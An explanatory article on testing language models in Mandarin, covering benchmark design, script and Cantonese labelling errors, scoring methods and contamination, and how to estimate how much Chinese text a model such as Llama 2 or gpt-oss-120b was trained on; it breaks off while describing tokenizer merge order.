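# Testing multilingual language models on Mandarin: comparable tests and which models count as Mandarin-trained

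## Mandarin, written Chinese and how a language model is tested

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers measure what these models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best-known early benchmarks were in English, and Chinese ones followed. Readers who see scores in both languages may naturally ask whether model A is better at Mandarin than model B, and whether either is as good in Mandarin as in English.

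Testing a language model on Mandarin involves deciding which test to use, how to account for the model's training history and how to score it. Parallel tests have the same content in Chinese and English, while native tests were written in Chinese from the start. A low Chinese score means something different for a model trained on a lot of Chinese text than for one whose training data included Chinese only by accident. The percentage of correct answers and a measure of how well a model predicts Chinese sentences may rank models in different orders.

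*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six models from Chinese developers with four from American and French ones, all with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). It used two main measures. One was Belebele, a set of 900 reading questions with the same content in 122 language variants, presented in *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024). The other was information parity, which compares how well a model predicts an English sentence with how well it predicts the translation. As a group, the Chinese models did better in Mandarin on both measures. On information parity, every Chinese model beat every Western one in simplified-character Mandarin. On the reading questions, however, Google's Gemma 2 came out on top and Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, lagged throughout, so which of those two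 is better at Mandarin depends on the measure.

### Spoken Mandarin and written Chinese

Mandarin is the standard spoken language of China, where it is officially called Putonghua. A law in force since 2001 makes Putonghua the standard spoken form of Chinese and standardized characters the written form. More than 80 percent of the population can communicate in Putonghua, according to *China revises law on standard spoken, written Chinese language* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua.

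Tests of language models rarely involve speech. Their questions are in standard written Chinese, a register that *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes as resting largely on modern standard Mandarin. Officials and scholars in imperial China wrote Literary Chinese, which early twentieth-century reformers replaced with this register, which is closer to spoken Mandarin. People who speak other varieties of Chinese write it too. Lau and colleagues point out that someone who says "I speak and write Chinese" can be a person who speaks Cantonese and writes Mandarin. A "Mandarin score" is nearly always a score on standard written Chinese and does not measure listening or speaking.

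Standard written Chinese uses simplified characters in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia, and traditional characters in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) explains that converting between them mostly means swapping one character for another. "Brand" is 商标 in simplified and 商標 in traditional characters, and "milk tea" is 奶茶 in both. But vocabulary also differs. A computer mouse is 鼠标 on the mainland and 滑鼠 in Taiwan, so a program that only swaps characters produces 鼠標, which is still the mainland word.

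The script alone seems to have little effect on a model's score. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding*, gave 20 models the same questions in traditional and simplified characters, and the average scores were 57.0 and 56.7 percent. Some individual models changed more: a Llama model tuned on Taiwanese text fell from 51.9 in traditional characters to 48.4 in simplified, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 62.3 to 64.1. The difference is larger for regional words. Lyu and colleagues gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the word. All but one of the models gave the right regional word significantly more often when the prompt was in simplified characters. The choice of script can therefore affect which of two models scores higher, especially when the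 questions draw on local life.

### Cantonese, classical Chinese and wrong labels

Cantonese, also called Yue, is a separate variety from Mandarin, and speakers of one cannot understand the other without study. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint study by national AI safety institutes, describes Cantonese as primarily spoken. People can also write it, in either script, and a Cantonese speaker can easily tell written Cantonese from written Mandarin.

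Cantonese and Mandarin are hard to tell apart in formal writing, and this is where dataset labels go wrong. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023) built a language detector, a program that labels a piece of text with its language, and tested it on FLORES-200, a set of professionally translated sentences. Its F1 score for Cantonese was 0.006. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of Cantonese sentences the detector found with the share of its Cantonese labels that were right.) An older detector scored 0.488 by mixing up Cantonese and traditional-character Chinese in both directions. They then showed the texts to four native speakers, who could not confidently separate the two either.

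The audit by Lau and colleagues suggests why. They ran a Cantonese classifier over the 3,120 sentences labelled Cantonese in FLEURS, a speech dataset that takes its sentences from an earlier version of FLORES. It classified 2,803 of them as standard written Chinese, found no distinguishing marks in the other 317, and classified none as Cantonese. If the sentences in FLORES-200 are similar, the new detector scored near zero largely because the test mislabelled them, and the detector was right to label them as Chinese in traditional characters.

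Language codes are also used inconsistently. The code "yue" stands for Cantonese, "cmn" for Mandarin and "zho" (or "zh") for Chinese as a whole, but people use "zh" in several senses. When volunteers labelled lines of web text by language for *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), 77 lines received both "cmn" and "zho" labels. To compare language detectors that use different codes, the paper cuts every label at the first hyphen or underscore, which turns "zh_Hant" (Chinese in traditional characters) into "zh" and loses the script. Detectors can also mistake other Chinese varieties for Mandarin. *Uralic Language Identification (ULI) 2020 shared task dataset* (2020) reports a detector that mistook Wu, the variety of the Shanghai region, for Mandarin over 30 percent of the time.

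These mix-ups probably cause only a small error in estimates of how much Mandarin a model has read, because other varieties are so rare in writing. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) searched every snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2013 to 2025, and had 477,298 Cantonese documents before the last quality filter and 31,505 after it. Just eight snapshots from 2025 yielded 2,500,553 documents in standard written Chinese with traditional characters, even after a keyword filter and a region check. The error is serious when Mandarin sentences are mislabelled as Cantonese, because a "Cantonese" score on them measures Mandarin.

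Classical Chinese, the older written language, also needs its own test because it differs from modern Chinese in grammar, vocabulary and writing conventions. *Fùxì* (2025), a benchmark for Classical Chinese, includes tasks such as generating poetry and completing couplets. Models sometimes answered its multiple-choice questions correctly but did less well when they had to compose. Formal modern prose still borrows classical constructions, so the two forms of the language overlap.

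### How a model comes to know a language

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and predicts. An English token is often a whole word or a piece of one. A Chinese token may be several characters, a single character or only part of one. Partial characters occur because some tokenizers fall back on bytes, the units in which computers store text, when a character is missing from their vocabulary, and a Chinese character usually takes up three bytes. Bandarkar and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models have this fallback. A model with it can accept any Chinese sentence as input, even if it has learned little Chinese.

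A language model is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text and adjusts its parameters according to its errors. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well continue a question with another question. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems, producing an instruction-tuned or chat model. A developer can also resume pretraining a finished model in another language. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, the developers did this with 784 million tokens, about a fifth of them English, before another round of post-training.

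Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model can score very differently, for reasons that may have little to do with Chinese. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports on Chinese-Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral with extra pretraining on Chinese. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test with about 11,500 multiple-choice questions, the base version scored 42.5 percent and the instruction-tuned version 50.0 percent without sample questions in the prompt. With solved samples, they scored 51.0 and 53.0 percent. Samples show a model what form the answer should take, so most of the original gap seems to come from answer format. Wen-Yi and colleagues also got different results from base and instruction-tuned models when they compared developers. Among base models, the Chinese ones scored higher on reading than the Western ones in almost every language tested, but among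 instruction-tuned models they led only in Mandarin.

Developers design a monolingual model to learn from one language, a bilingual model from two and a multilingual model from many. *CantoNLU* (2025), a Cantonese benchmark, compares a monolingual Cantonese model with a Mandarin model and a third that began as a Mandarin model and had further pretraining in Cantonese. The languages a model is designed for may not be the only ones in its training text. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a test made from Chinese examination questions, classifies GPT-4 and Llama as English-oriented, although both could process Chinese because a small part of their pretraining text was Chinese. GPT-4 scored 66.4 percent, well ahead of every Chinese-oriented model tested. How much Chinese text makes a model "Mandarin-trained" is therefore a separate question.

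### Two ways to score an answer

Most Chinese tests use multiple-choice questions, and there are two basic ways to find out which option a model has chosen. An item from C-EVAL's college economics section illustrates both. The model has to complete a sentence that begins 洛伦兹曲线越是向横轴凸出, "the more the Lorenz curve bulges toward the horizontal axis". The Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest tenth of a population, the poorest two tenths and so on. A deeper bulge means that the poor receive less and that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is larger. The right answer is A.

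One method reads the model's probabilities. The tester gives the model the question and the four options, followed by 答案：("answer:"), and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. With invented numbers:

| Option | Gini coefficient | Income | Probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | larger | more unequal | 0.40 |
| B | larger | more equal | 0.10 |
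| C | smaller | more unequal | 0.08 |
| D | smaller | more equal | 0.30 |

The remaining 0.12 belongs to tokens other than the four letters, and the tester ignores it. A has the highest probability of the four, so the model scores a point. It would score the point even if A were unlikely, as long as B, C and D were each less likely.

A variant leaves out the letters and scores the full text of each option by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. This favors short options, because every additional token lowers the sum. Options B and D are one character shorter than A and C, because "unequal" in Chinese is "equal" with 不 ("not") in front. Suppose option A has 12 tokens and a total of −6.0, and option D has 11 tokens and a total of −5.7. Option D has the higher total, so the model is marked wrong. On the average per token, option A wins, −0.50 against −0.52, and the same model is marked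 right.

The other method lets the model write a reply, which a program then searches for the letter of an answer. The model may write only 选A ("choose A"), or reason for several sentences before naming a letter. Huang and colleagues used search patterns to find the letter. It was often hard to extract when models reasoned at length without solved examples in the prompt, so the researchers report results with written reasoning only for prompts that contained five examples. A reply that correctly explains that the Gini coefficient grows but names no letter counts as wrong unless the program allows for it.

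Scoring by probability suits base models, which may not answer in a usable form, and scoring written answers suits chat models, whose users see only what they write. Some companies also offer their models only through an interface that hides the probabilities. Bandarkar and colleagues scored base models by probability and chat models by their written answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 90.9 percent on the English questions, with its highest-probability answer counted and five examples in the prompt. The chat version scored 78.8 percent when it was given only instructions and wrote the letter of its answer. The two tests differed in post-training, examples and scoring method, so the 12-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. The same caution applies to a table that compares one developer's base model with another's chat model in Chinese.

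### Chance level and contamination

The chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 25 percent on questions with four options. Huang and colleagues include it as a row in their results table, where the weakest model scores only slightly higher, at 29.6 percent. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score 62.5 percent. On a test of 900 four-option questions, blind guessing will score between about 22 and 28 percent 19 times out of 20, so a score of 27 percent is not evidence that a model knows any Chinese.

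Partial knowledge raises the expected score above 25 percent. Someone who knows only that a large Gini coefficient means inequality can rule out options B and C in the item above, since each contradicts itself, and then has an even chance of choosing correctly. Written answers can lower the score, because a reply with no recognizable letter earns nothing. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a floor for written answers.

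A score can also be too high because of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. National examinations in China circulate widely online, so a program that gathers web pages for pretraining will collect them. Huang and colleagues therefore preferred mock examinations and small local ones, took most of them from PDF and Word files instead of plain web text, and kept the answers to the main test set private. These steps lower the risk but do not remove it, because files on the open web can still be collected.

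Training data can contaminate a test indirectly. Belebele's reading passages come from FLORES-200, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ was trained to translate with FLORES data. Its training data therefore included material from the same source as the passages, though not the questions that Bandarkar and colleagues wrote about them. They reported BLOOMZ's average of 43.2 percent across the 122 language variants but left that score out of their analysis.

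## What it means for a model to be Mandarin-trained

People may call a model Mandarin-trained because its developer says it was built for Chinese, or based on the percentage of Chinese in its training text or the number of Chinese tokens. They may also infer that it was trained on Chinese because it does well on Chinese tests. These four criteria often give different results for the same model.

The share of Chinese in a model's training data and the amount of Chinese are the easiest measures to mix up. Suppose one developer trains a model on 10 trillion mostly English tokens, 0.5 percent of them Chinese, and another trains a model on 20 billion tokens, all of them Chinese. The first model has learned from 50 billion Chinese tokens, two and a half times as many as the second.

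Whichever criterion is used, it also matters whether Chinese text was used in pretraining or post-training, because the effects differ. It also matters whether "Chinese model" refers to the developer's country or the language of the training data, since the two are separate.

### Stated intention and the developer's country

The developer's own description is the simplest criterion to apply, but it misses a lot. Meta tuned Llama 3 (2024) for eight languages, which *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) lists as English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, but not Chinese. Yet more than 5 percent of the pretraining text was in over 30 languages other than English, according to Meta's figures in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). In *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (2024), Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues tested Llama 3 and a model from Mistral, whose stated focus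 is on European languages. Both did best in Mandarin and Western languages, ahead of Japanese and Korean.

*CLEVA* (2023), an early platform for testing models in Chinese, classified them by their developers' focus. It counted models as Chinese if their developers had taken special measures to improve their Chinese, and counted GPT-4, Claude and Llama as English. Most of the high-ranked models were English ones. This may partly reflect the selection, since the platform included more Chinese-focused models and these varied widely in quality. Even so, an English focus clearly did not predict a poor result in Chinese.

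The developer's country is also a poor guide to whether a model is Mandarin-trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by post-training a base model that Meta had pretrained in the United States. In 2025, Wen-Yi and colleagues counted it among their six Chinese models but left it out when they compared the Chinese models as a group with the Western ones.

Apertus, an open model from Swiss institutions, is the opposite case, trained on a great deal of Mandarin. One of its sources is FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages that includes 578 million Mandarin documents, 12.66 percent of the total and second only to Russian. Mandarin's share of Apertus's training data is smaller because FineWeb-2 leaves out English and, according to *Apertus* (2025), the developers kept only the best 10 or 33 percent of the documents in Chinese and 19 other large languages. That leaves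 between 58 and 191 million Mandarin documents.

### The language coverage of Chinese developers' models

If a model's country of origin matched its training languages, models from Chinese companies would have a distinctive pattern of performance across languages. In 2024, Wen-Yi and colleagues looked for such a pattern in six models that Chinese companies had pretrained from scratch, with Llama 3 and Mistral for comparison. They tested the models in 18 languages on reading questions and on predicting translated sentences. To score prediction, they added up the improbability of every token in a sentence rather than averaging it per token, because different tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

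They found no clear difference between the Chinese models and the others, except that the Chinese models were slightly better at Mandarin. Both groups tended to score higher on languages with more speakers. The correlation between reading accuracy and the log of the number of speakers was 0.837 for the Chinese models and 0.884 for the others. The technical reports for the Chinese models named no languages except English and Mandarin, even where they mentioned multilingual data.

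The 2025 study found a clearer lead in Mandarin. Wen-Yi and colleagues asked whether Chinese developers had also invested in other languages of China or the wider region, and found no evidence that they had. The Chinese models were good at French and German, but most models from both groups could not identify a text in Uyghur, and all did badly with Kazakh. The two groups' average scores across languages correlated at 0.925 for information parity and 0.991 for reading.

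The researchers take these correlations as a sign that Chinese and Western developers may train on similar mixtures of languages. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the languages ranged from English to Jingpho, a minority language in which the models scored near chance, and almost any two groups of competent models would agree over such a range. Correlations also don't show whether the two groups' scores are equally high. One group could have learned from a hundred times as much Chinese as the other, and its scores across the languages could still fall in much the same order.

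The developers' own reports could settle the matter, but they say little. Wen-Yi and colleagues collected what five Chinese developers disclose:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | What the developer says about languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | a significant portion in English and Chinese (stated for Qwen2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8 trillion (for DeepSeek-V3) | coverage beyond English and Chinese (stated for DeepSeek-V3) |
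| InternLM3 | 4 trillion | Chinese and English web pages make up 86.46 percent (stated for InternLM2) |
| Yi-1.5 | 3.1 trillion | English and Chinese (stated for Yi) |
| Baichuan 2 | 2.6 trillion | unclear |

None of these entries separates Chinese from English. Qwen2.5 clearly learned from a lot of Chinese, since even 1 percent of its 18 trillion training tokens would be 180 billion. But outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese share is 5 percent or 40 percent.

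### Llama 2 and GPT-3

Meta published more about Llama 2, an English-centric model from 2023 that is now of historical interest, and so it is possible to work out a dose. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, reproduce the figures. Meta ran a language detector over the documents in the pretraining data and accepted a label if the detector's confidence reached 0.5. English made up 89.70 percent of documents and Chinese 0.13 percent. Another 8.38 percent had no accepted label, partly because they were program code. Llama 2 learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so if Chinese documents were as long as the others, the amount of Chinese was

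0.0013 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 2,600,000,000 tokens.

Llama 2 hardly counts as Mandarin-trained by the share of its training data that is Chinese, but it compares well with models trained only on Chinese by the amount. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) tested small models trained from scratch on between 10 million and 3 billion tokens of Chinese. About 1 billion tokens were enough for a model with about 500 million parameters to reach roughly 80 percent accuracy on the paper's test of Chinese grammar. Llama 2 was probably trained on more than twice that many Chinese tokens, although its training data was mostly English.

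The comparison makes Llama 2's Chinese training data look larger than it was, because the two sets of tokens are not the same size. *Data Mixture Inference* notes that Meta reused the tokenizer of the first Llama, whose Wikipedia text covered only languages in Latin or Cyrillic script. This tokenizer probably breaks many Chinese characters into bytes, using up to three tokens per character. In the worst case, 2.6 billion tokens would hold fewer than 0.9 billion characters, whereas a tokenizer made for Chinese often fits several characters into one token. Llama 2's training data also had almost 700 English documents for every Chinese one.

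The training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had nearly the same share of Chinese as Llama 2's. *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts it at 0.10 percent. The document counts in Kew and colleagues give 0.12 percent for simplified and 0.04 percent for traditional characters, probably a different result because one source counts words and the other documents. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so these shares amount to between 0.3 and 0.5 billion tokens of Chinese, at most a fifth of the amount in Llama 2.

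Shares this small are also hard to measure. Kew and colleagues ran a language detector over about 320 million documents from the main web source for Falcon, another English-centric model, and found 0.013 percent traditional and 0.005 percent simplified Chinese. Their results also rank Malay and Swahili above French, which is hard to believe of a general web crawl and suggests that the detector's errors are about as large as the shares themselves.

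Researchers do not agree on what to call such amounts. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) classifies Chinese as a high-resource language for Llama 2 because only a few other languages had a larger share of the training data. *All Languages Matter* warns that the most widely used languages are not necessarily high-resource for a language model, and cites shares of GPT-3's training data that were ten times as large. A language's share of the training data is therefore more informative than the label "high-resource."

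### Chinese text in "English" training data

Foreign text gets into training data even when developers try to keep it out. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined the training data of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three older models that their developers had presented as English. They ran a language detector on each line of six text collections, including English Wikipedia, a news collection and C4, a web crawl that its makers had already filtered for English. They counted a line as non-English if the detector was more than 60 percent confident that it was. For C4, they checked only the first 50 million examples, about 14 percent, and projected the total.

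They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most contained only non-English text. Others mixed English with another language, or gave a phrase with its translation. The detector did worst on a collection of stories, where about a quarter of the flagged lines were ordinary English, often snippets of dialogue.

Non-English text made up 0.78 percent of the RoBERTa data (about 222 million tokens) and 0.22 percent of the T5 data (about 406 million tokens). Very little of it was Chinese. The RoBERTa data had 40.3 million tokens of Spanish and 44,800 of Chinese, though the Chinese figure is probably much too low. The English tokens average nearly six bytes, about the length of an English word with its space, so the researchers seem to have counted words by splitting the text at spaces. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so this method may count a whole clause as one token.

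Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the models in more than 50 languages on predicting missing words and on labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on. They compared each model's results with the amount of training text in each language, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree. For the large RoBERTa model, the correlation was 0.674 for word labeling and −0.685 for predicting missing words, where lower scores are better. The model therefore tended to do better on both tasks in languages with more training text. Similarity to English mattered less than the amount of text.

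The correlation on word labeling was between 0.31 and 0.37 for BERT and 0.131 for T5. The likely reason is that their tokenizers replace characters outside their vocabulary with a placeholder. This affected 40 percent of BERT's tokens in Japanese text, which shares many characters with Chinese. RoBERTa encodes such characters as bytes instead, so it loses none of them. Controlling for languages not written in Latin script raised the T5 correlation to 0.313. The absolute amount of Chinese text therefore matters little if the tokenizer discards most of it.

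These are correlations, and the tasks were simple. Blevins and Zettlemoyer point out that the decisive experiment would be to retrain the models on text verified to be English only, which they consider nearly impossible because language detectors make mistakes.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the mixture directly by pretraining models in two ways. In one, the total amount of text stayed fixed, so more English meant less of everything else. In the other, the non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens while added English raised the total to as much as 225 billion, which lowered the share of non-English text but not its amount. With a fixed total, a model with 1.1 billion parameters predicted non-English text about equally well until English reached roughly 40 percent of the mixture, so losing two fifths of the non-English text made little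 difference at that scale. The relation between the amount of text and skill is therefore unlikely to be a straight line, and going from 1 to 3 billion tokens may matter more than going from 100 to 300 billion.

### Pretraining and post-training

Post-training adds much less text than pretraining, but it can change a model's answers in Chinese considerably. To separate the effects of the two, Kew and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations, then replaced 200 of them with Spanish examples, another 200 with Russian, and so on through German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the replies on a six-point scale, and a reply in the wrong language automatically got the lowest rating.

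For the languages best represented in pretraining, including Chinese, helpfulness rose significantly once the tuning data covered two languages and leveled off at three. Languages missing from the tuning data gained about as much as those in it. For Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which barely appeared in Llama 2's pretraining data, the replies could look convincing at first but were mostly nonsense. On multiple-choice questions that test common sense, adding more tuning languages brought no consistent gain in any language.

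In this experiment, post-training taught the model to reply in the user's language, and pretraining determined whether those replies made sense. A model pretrained on enough Chinese can become a usable Chinese chatbot without any Chinese examples in post-training. The small amounts of Chinese post-training data used here did not make up for too little Chinese in pretraining. Continued pretraining, as with the Chinese version of Mistral's Mixtral, belongs with pretraining because it adds Chinese text on a larger scale.

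### The hardest case: gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with downloadable parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the pretraining dataset as "mostly English", with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dataset's size as trillions of tokens. It also reports scores on MMLU, a broad English knowledge test, and on MMMLU, a version that professionals translated into 14 languages.

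| Percent correct, gpt-oss-120b | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 84.6 | 85.9 |
| Chinese | 77.9 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Swahili | 59.9 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Yoruba | 49.7 | 58.1 | 62.4 |

At high effort, the model scores 6.4 points lower in Chinese than in English. It counts as an English model by its developers' stated intention and probably by the share of English in its training data, but its demonstrated competence in Chinese makes it a Chinese model as well. Inferring from its good Chinese score that it was trained on Chinese relies on three premises, each of which needs qualification.

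The argument assumes that the model scores well in Chinese, but that depends on the test and how the tester runs it. In *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, gpt-oss-120b scored 20 percent on C-EVAL's Chinese examination questions, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 28 percent. The evaluation treats this as a major weakness in Chinese, but a fault in the setup is a likelier explanation. Both scores are close to chance, and a model that can answer most of MMMLU in Chinese should do far better. The scoring program may not have recognized the form of the answers, for example, and OpenAI warns that the models need a particular chat format to perform at their best. The premise probably still holds, but only the MMMLU score clearly supports it.

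The argument also assumes that a good score on a Chinese test shows a good command of Chinese, but the score can partly reflect skill in English. MMMLU asks about subjects such as physics and law, and a model can learn most of the answers from English text, needing only enough Chinese to understand the question. Reasoning also helps, since the Chinese score rises by 5.7 points from low to high effort with the same training. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that skill in English carries over to other languages. They measured how often a model's internal representation of a sentence was closer to that of its English translation than to any other sentence in the set. Across languages, this measure correlated at 0.90 on average with scores on three translated tests. Llama 2 matched sentences with their translations better than OLMo, another English-centric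 model. OLMo was much better in English, scoring 77 percent against 48 on the Belebele reading questions, but outside English their averages were fairly close, at 36 and 30 percent.

Finally, the argument assumes that a model can learn Chinese only from Chinese text. A model almost certainly needs some Chinese text, since English text alone does not show what the characters mean. The nonsensical replies in Greek and Hindi that Kew and colleagues report also suggest this. It is less clear how much Chinese text a model needs. A "mostly English" training set could be 0.1 percent Chinese or 10 percent. Even at Llama 2's share of 0.13 percent, 2 trillion tokens would contain 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, and a filter for English might leave many of them in place. Chinese text could also have entered in post-training. OpenAI says that this stage used problems from coding, mathematics, science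 and other fields, but does not name their languages.

gpt-oss-120b scores 21 points lower in Yoruba than in Chinese, so knowledge and reasoning acquired in English can't fully explain its Chinese score. The quality of the translations and the tokenizer may contribute to the gap, but the most obvious explanation is the amount of training text in each language. The model therefore almost certainly learned from a substantial amount of Chinese, perhaps billions of tokens. Chinese may still have been a small share of its training data, and OpenAI may not have set out to teach it Chinese.

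### A working definition

The absolute amount of Chinese text, together with the training stage at which it entered, is the most useful of the four criteria for comparing test scores. A model is Mandarin-trained to the extent that it learned from standard written Chinese, and a full description gives the number of tokens of that text separately for pretraining (including any continued pretraining) and post-training. It should also give the Chinese share of the training text, because Chinese competes with the other languages for the model's capacity. If the developer has not disclosed the amount, the description should list it as unknown and give whatever limits the evidence allows.

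The billion tokens from the grammar experiment are a rough point of reference, not a threshold. A model needs far more text than that to learn facts about Chinese history or law that appear mainly in Chinese. Under this definition, the base models of GPT-3 and Llama 2 had pretraining doses of 0.3 to 0.5 billion and about 2.6 billion tokens, respectively. Qwen2.5's dose is undisclosed but was probably in the hundreds of billions of tokens or more. gpt-oss-120b was pretrained on trillions of tokens, mostly English, and its dose is unknown for both pretraining and post-training.

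## How to find out whether a model saw Mandarin in training

Developers seldom publish how much Chinese text a model was trained on, so anyone comparing Chinese scores usually has to estimate it. The best evidence is the training text itself, if the developer has released it, and the next best is the developer's table of language shares. If neither is available, researchers can estimate the amount from the tokenizer, the text the model produces without a prompt, or the way it handles Chinese. These methods assume that the evidence reflects the training data, which is not true for some well-known models.

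### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish their pretraining text in full, such as Dolma, the corpus behind the English-centric model OLMo. Anyone can download such a corpus, count the Chinese documents and read some of them. They can also check things that are hard to find out otherwise, such as how much of the Chinese is in traditional characters, or whether questions from a Chinese test appear in the text.

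Reading the Chinese text matters because a count does not separate spam from other writing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, searched the Chinese part of mC4, a public collection of web pages in many languages, for phrases from pornography, gambling sites and similar spam. Such phrases made up 2.14 percent of the Chinese text. They appeared even on a news site, where one gambling phrase occurred 67 times.

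The published corpus may also differ from the data the model was trained on, because developers may filter a corpus, as the Apertus developers did with FineWeb-2, or repeat parts of it before training. A count of the Mandarin text should therefore apply the same filtering and repetition as the training recipe.

### Language identification when Chinese is rare

Training data can contain trillions of tokens, too many to read, so researchers use a language detector, or language identifier, such as fastText to estimate how much of the text is in each language. The detector learns from texts in known languages which character sequences are typical of each one, then uses them to calculate the probability that a new document is in each language.

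An identifier misses some Chinese documents and labels some others as Chinese by mistake. How much this matters depends on how common Chinese is. Suppose, with invented rates, that an identifier finds 95 percent of Chinese documents and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of all other documents as Chinese. These would be its results on two corpora of a million documents each:

| | Corpus with 10% Chinese | Corpus with 0.1% Chinese |
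|---|---|---|
| Chinese documents | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Chinese documents found | 95,000 | 950 |
| Other documents labeled Chinese | 900 | 999 |
| Share of Chinese reported | 9.59% | 0.195% |

When Chinese makes up 10 percent of the corpus, the reported share is slightly low. When it makes up 0.1 percent, the reported share is almost double the true share, and more than half of the documents labeled Chinese are not Chinese.

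A user who knows the identifier's error rates can correct for them. If it finds a share *r* of the Chinese documents, wrongly labels a share *f* of the others as Chinese, and labels a share *p* of all documents as Chinese, the true share is (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). In the example, this is (0.00195 − 0.001) / (0.95 − 0.001), or 0.1 percent. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to many categories at once, though these are kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and code, rather than languages. They measure how often a classifier mistakes each category for each of the others, then look for the mixture that best explains the observed labels.

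The correction is accurate only if the assumed error rates are. If the identifier's real false-alarm rate on this corpus were 0.05 percent and the user assumed 0.1 percent, the corrected share would be about 0.05 percent, half the true value. A more direct check is to read a few hundred of the documents labeled Chinese, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer did with the foreign lines in English corpora. Multiplying the labeled share by the fraction that really is Chinese removes the false alarms without an assumed rate, but it doesn't account for Chinese documents the identifier missed.

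Ordinary English contains no Chinese characters, so most false alarms probably come from Japanese, which shares many of them, and from corrupted text. A language identifier that gives each document a single label also misses Chinese in mixed documents, because it usually labels an English page with one Chinese paragraph as English.

### Developers' language tables

A developer can count all of its training data and publish the results, as in Meta's table for Llama 2, but outsiders cannot check how many documents the language identifier mislabeled. Meta's table also leaves out post-training data.

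Such tables are now very rare. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. To meet the criterion on languages, a developer must list every language that makes up at least 1 percent of the training data, give its share to two significant figures and describe how it labeled the languages. Only Llama 2 and the first group of Falcon models met it, both from 2023. By contrast, 37 of the 41 releases gave the size of the training data.

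Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were among the releases that did not meet the criterion. Neither did Llama 3.1, although its predecessor had. Meta describes a fastText filter that covers 176 languages and says that 8 percent of the training mixture was multilingual, but does not break this down by language. None of the 14 releases with open training data met the criterion either, though anyone can count the text in each language in that data. The audit covers only a selection of releases, with a cutoff of August 29, 2026, and excludes gpt-oss and the Kimi and GLM models from China. Releases that failed may still have disclosed partial information, such as that a dataset is "mostly English".

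A developer could meet this criterion in full without reporting Chinese, because it need not list languages that make up less than 1 percent of the training data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, almost 100 billion tokens of Chinese could go unreported, nearly 40 times the amount Llama 2 was trained on.

### What the order of merges shows

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. The developer splits a large sample of text into bytes. A program then finds the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes or tokens, replaces it with a new token throughout the sample, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size, often 100,000 tokens or more. For example, if *h* followed by *e* is the most frequent pair, the program creates the token *he*, and a later round may join *t* and *he* into *the*.

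The program saves the merges in order because the tokenizer must apply them to new text in that order. The order therefore reflects frequency. For example, the pair at position 500 was the most frequent one in the sample after the first 499 merges. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models too, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

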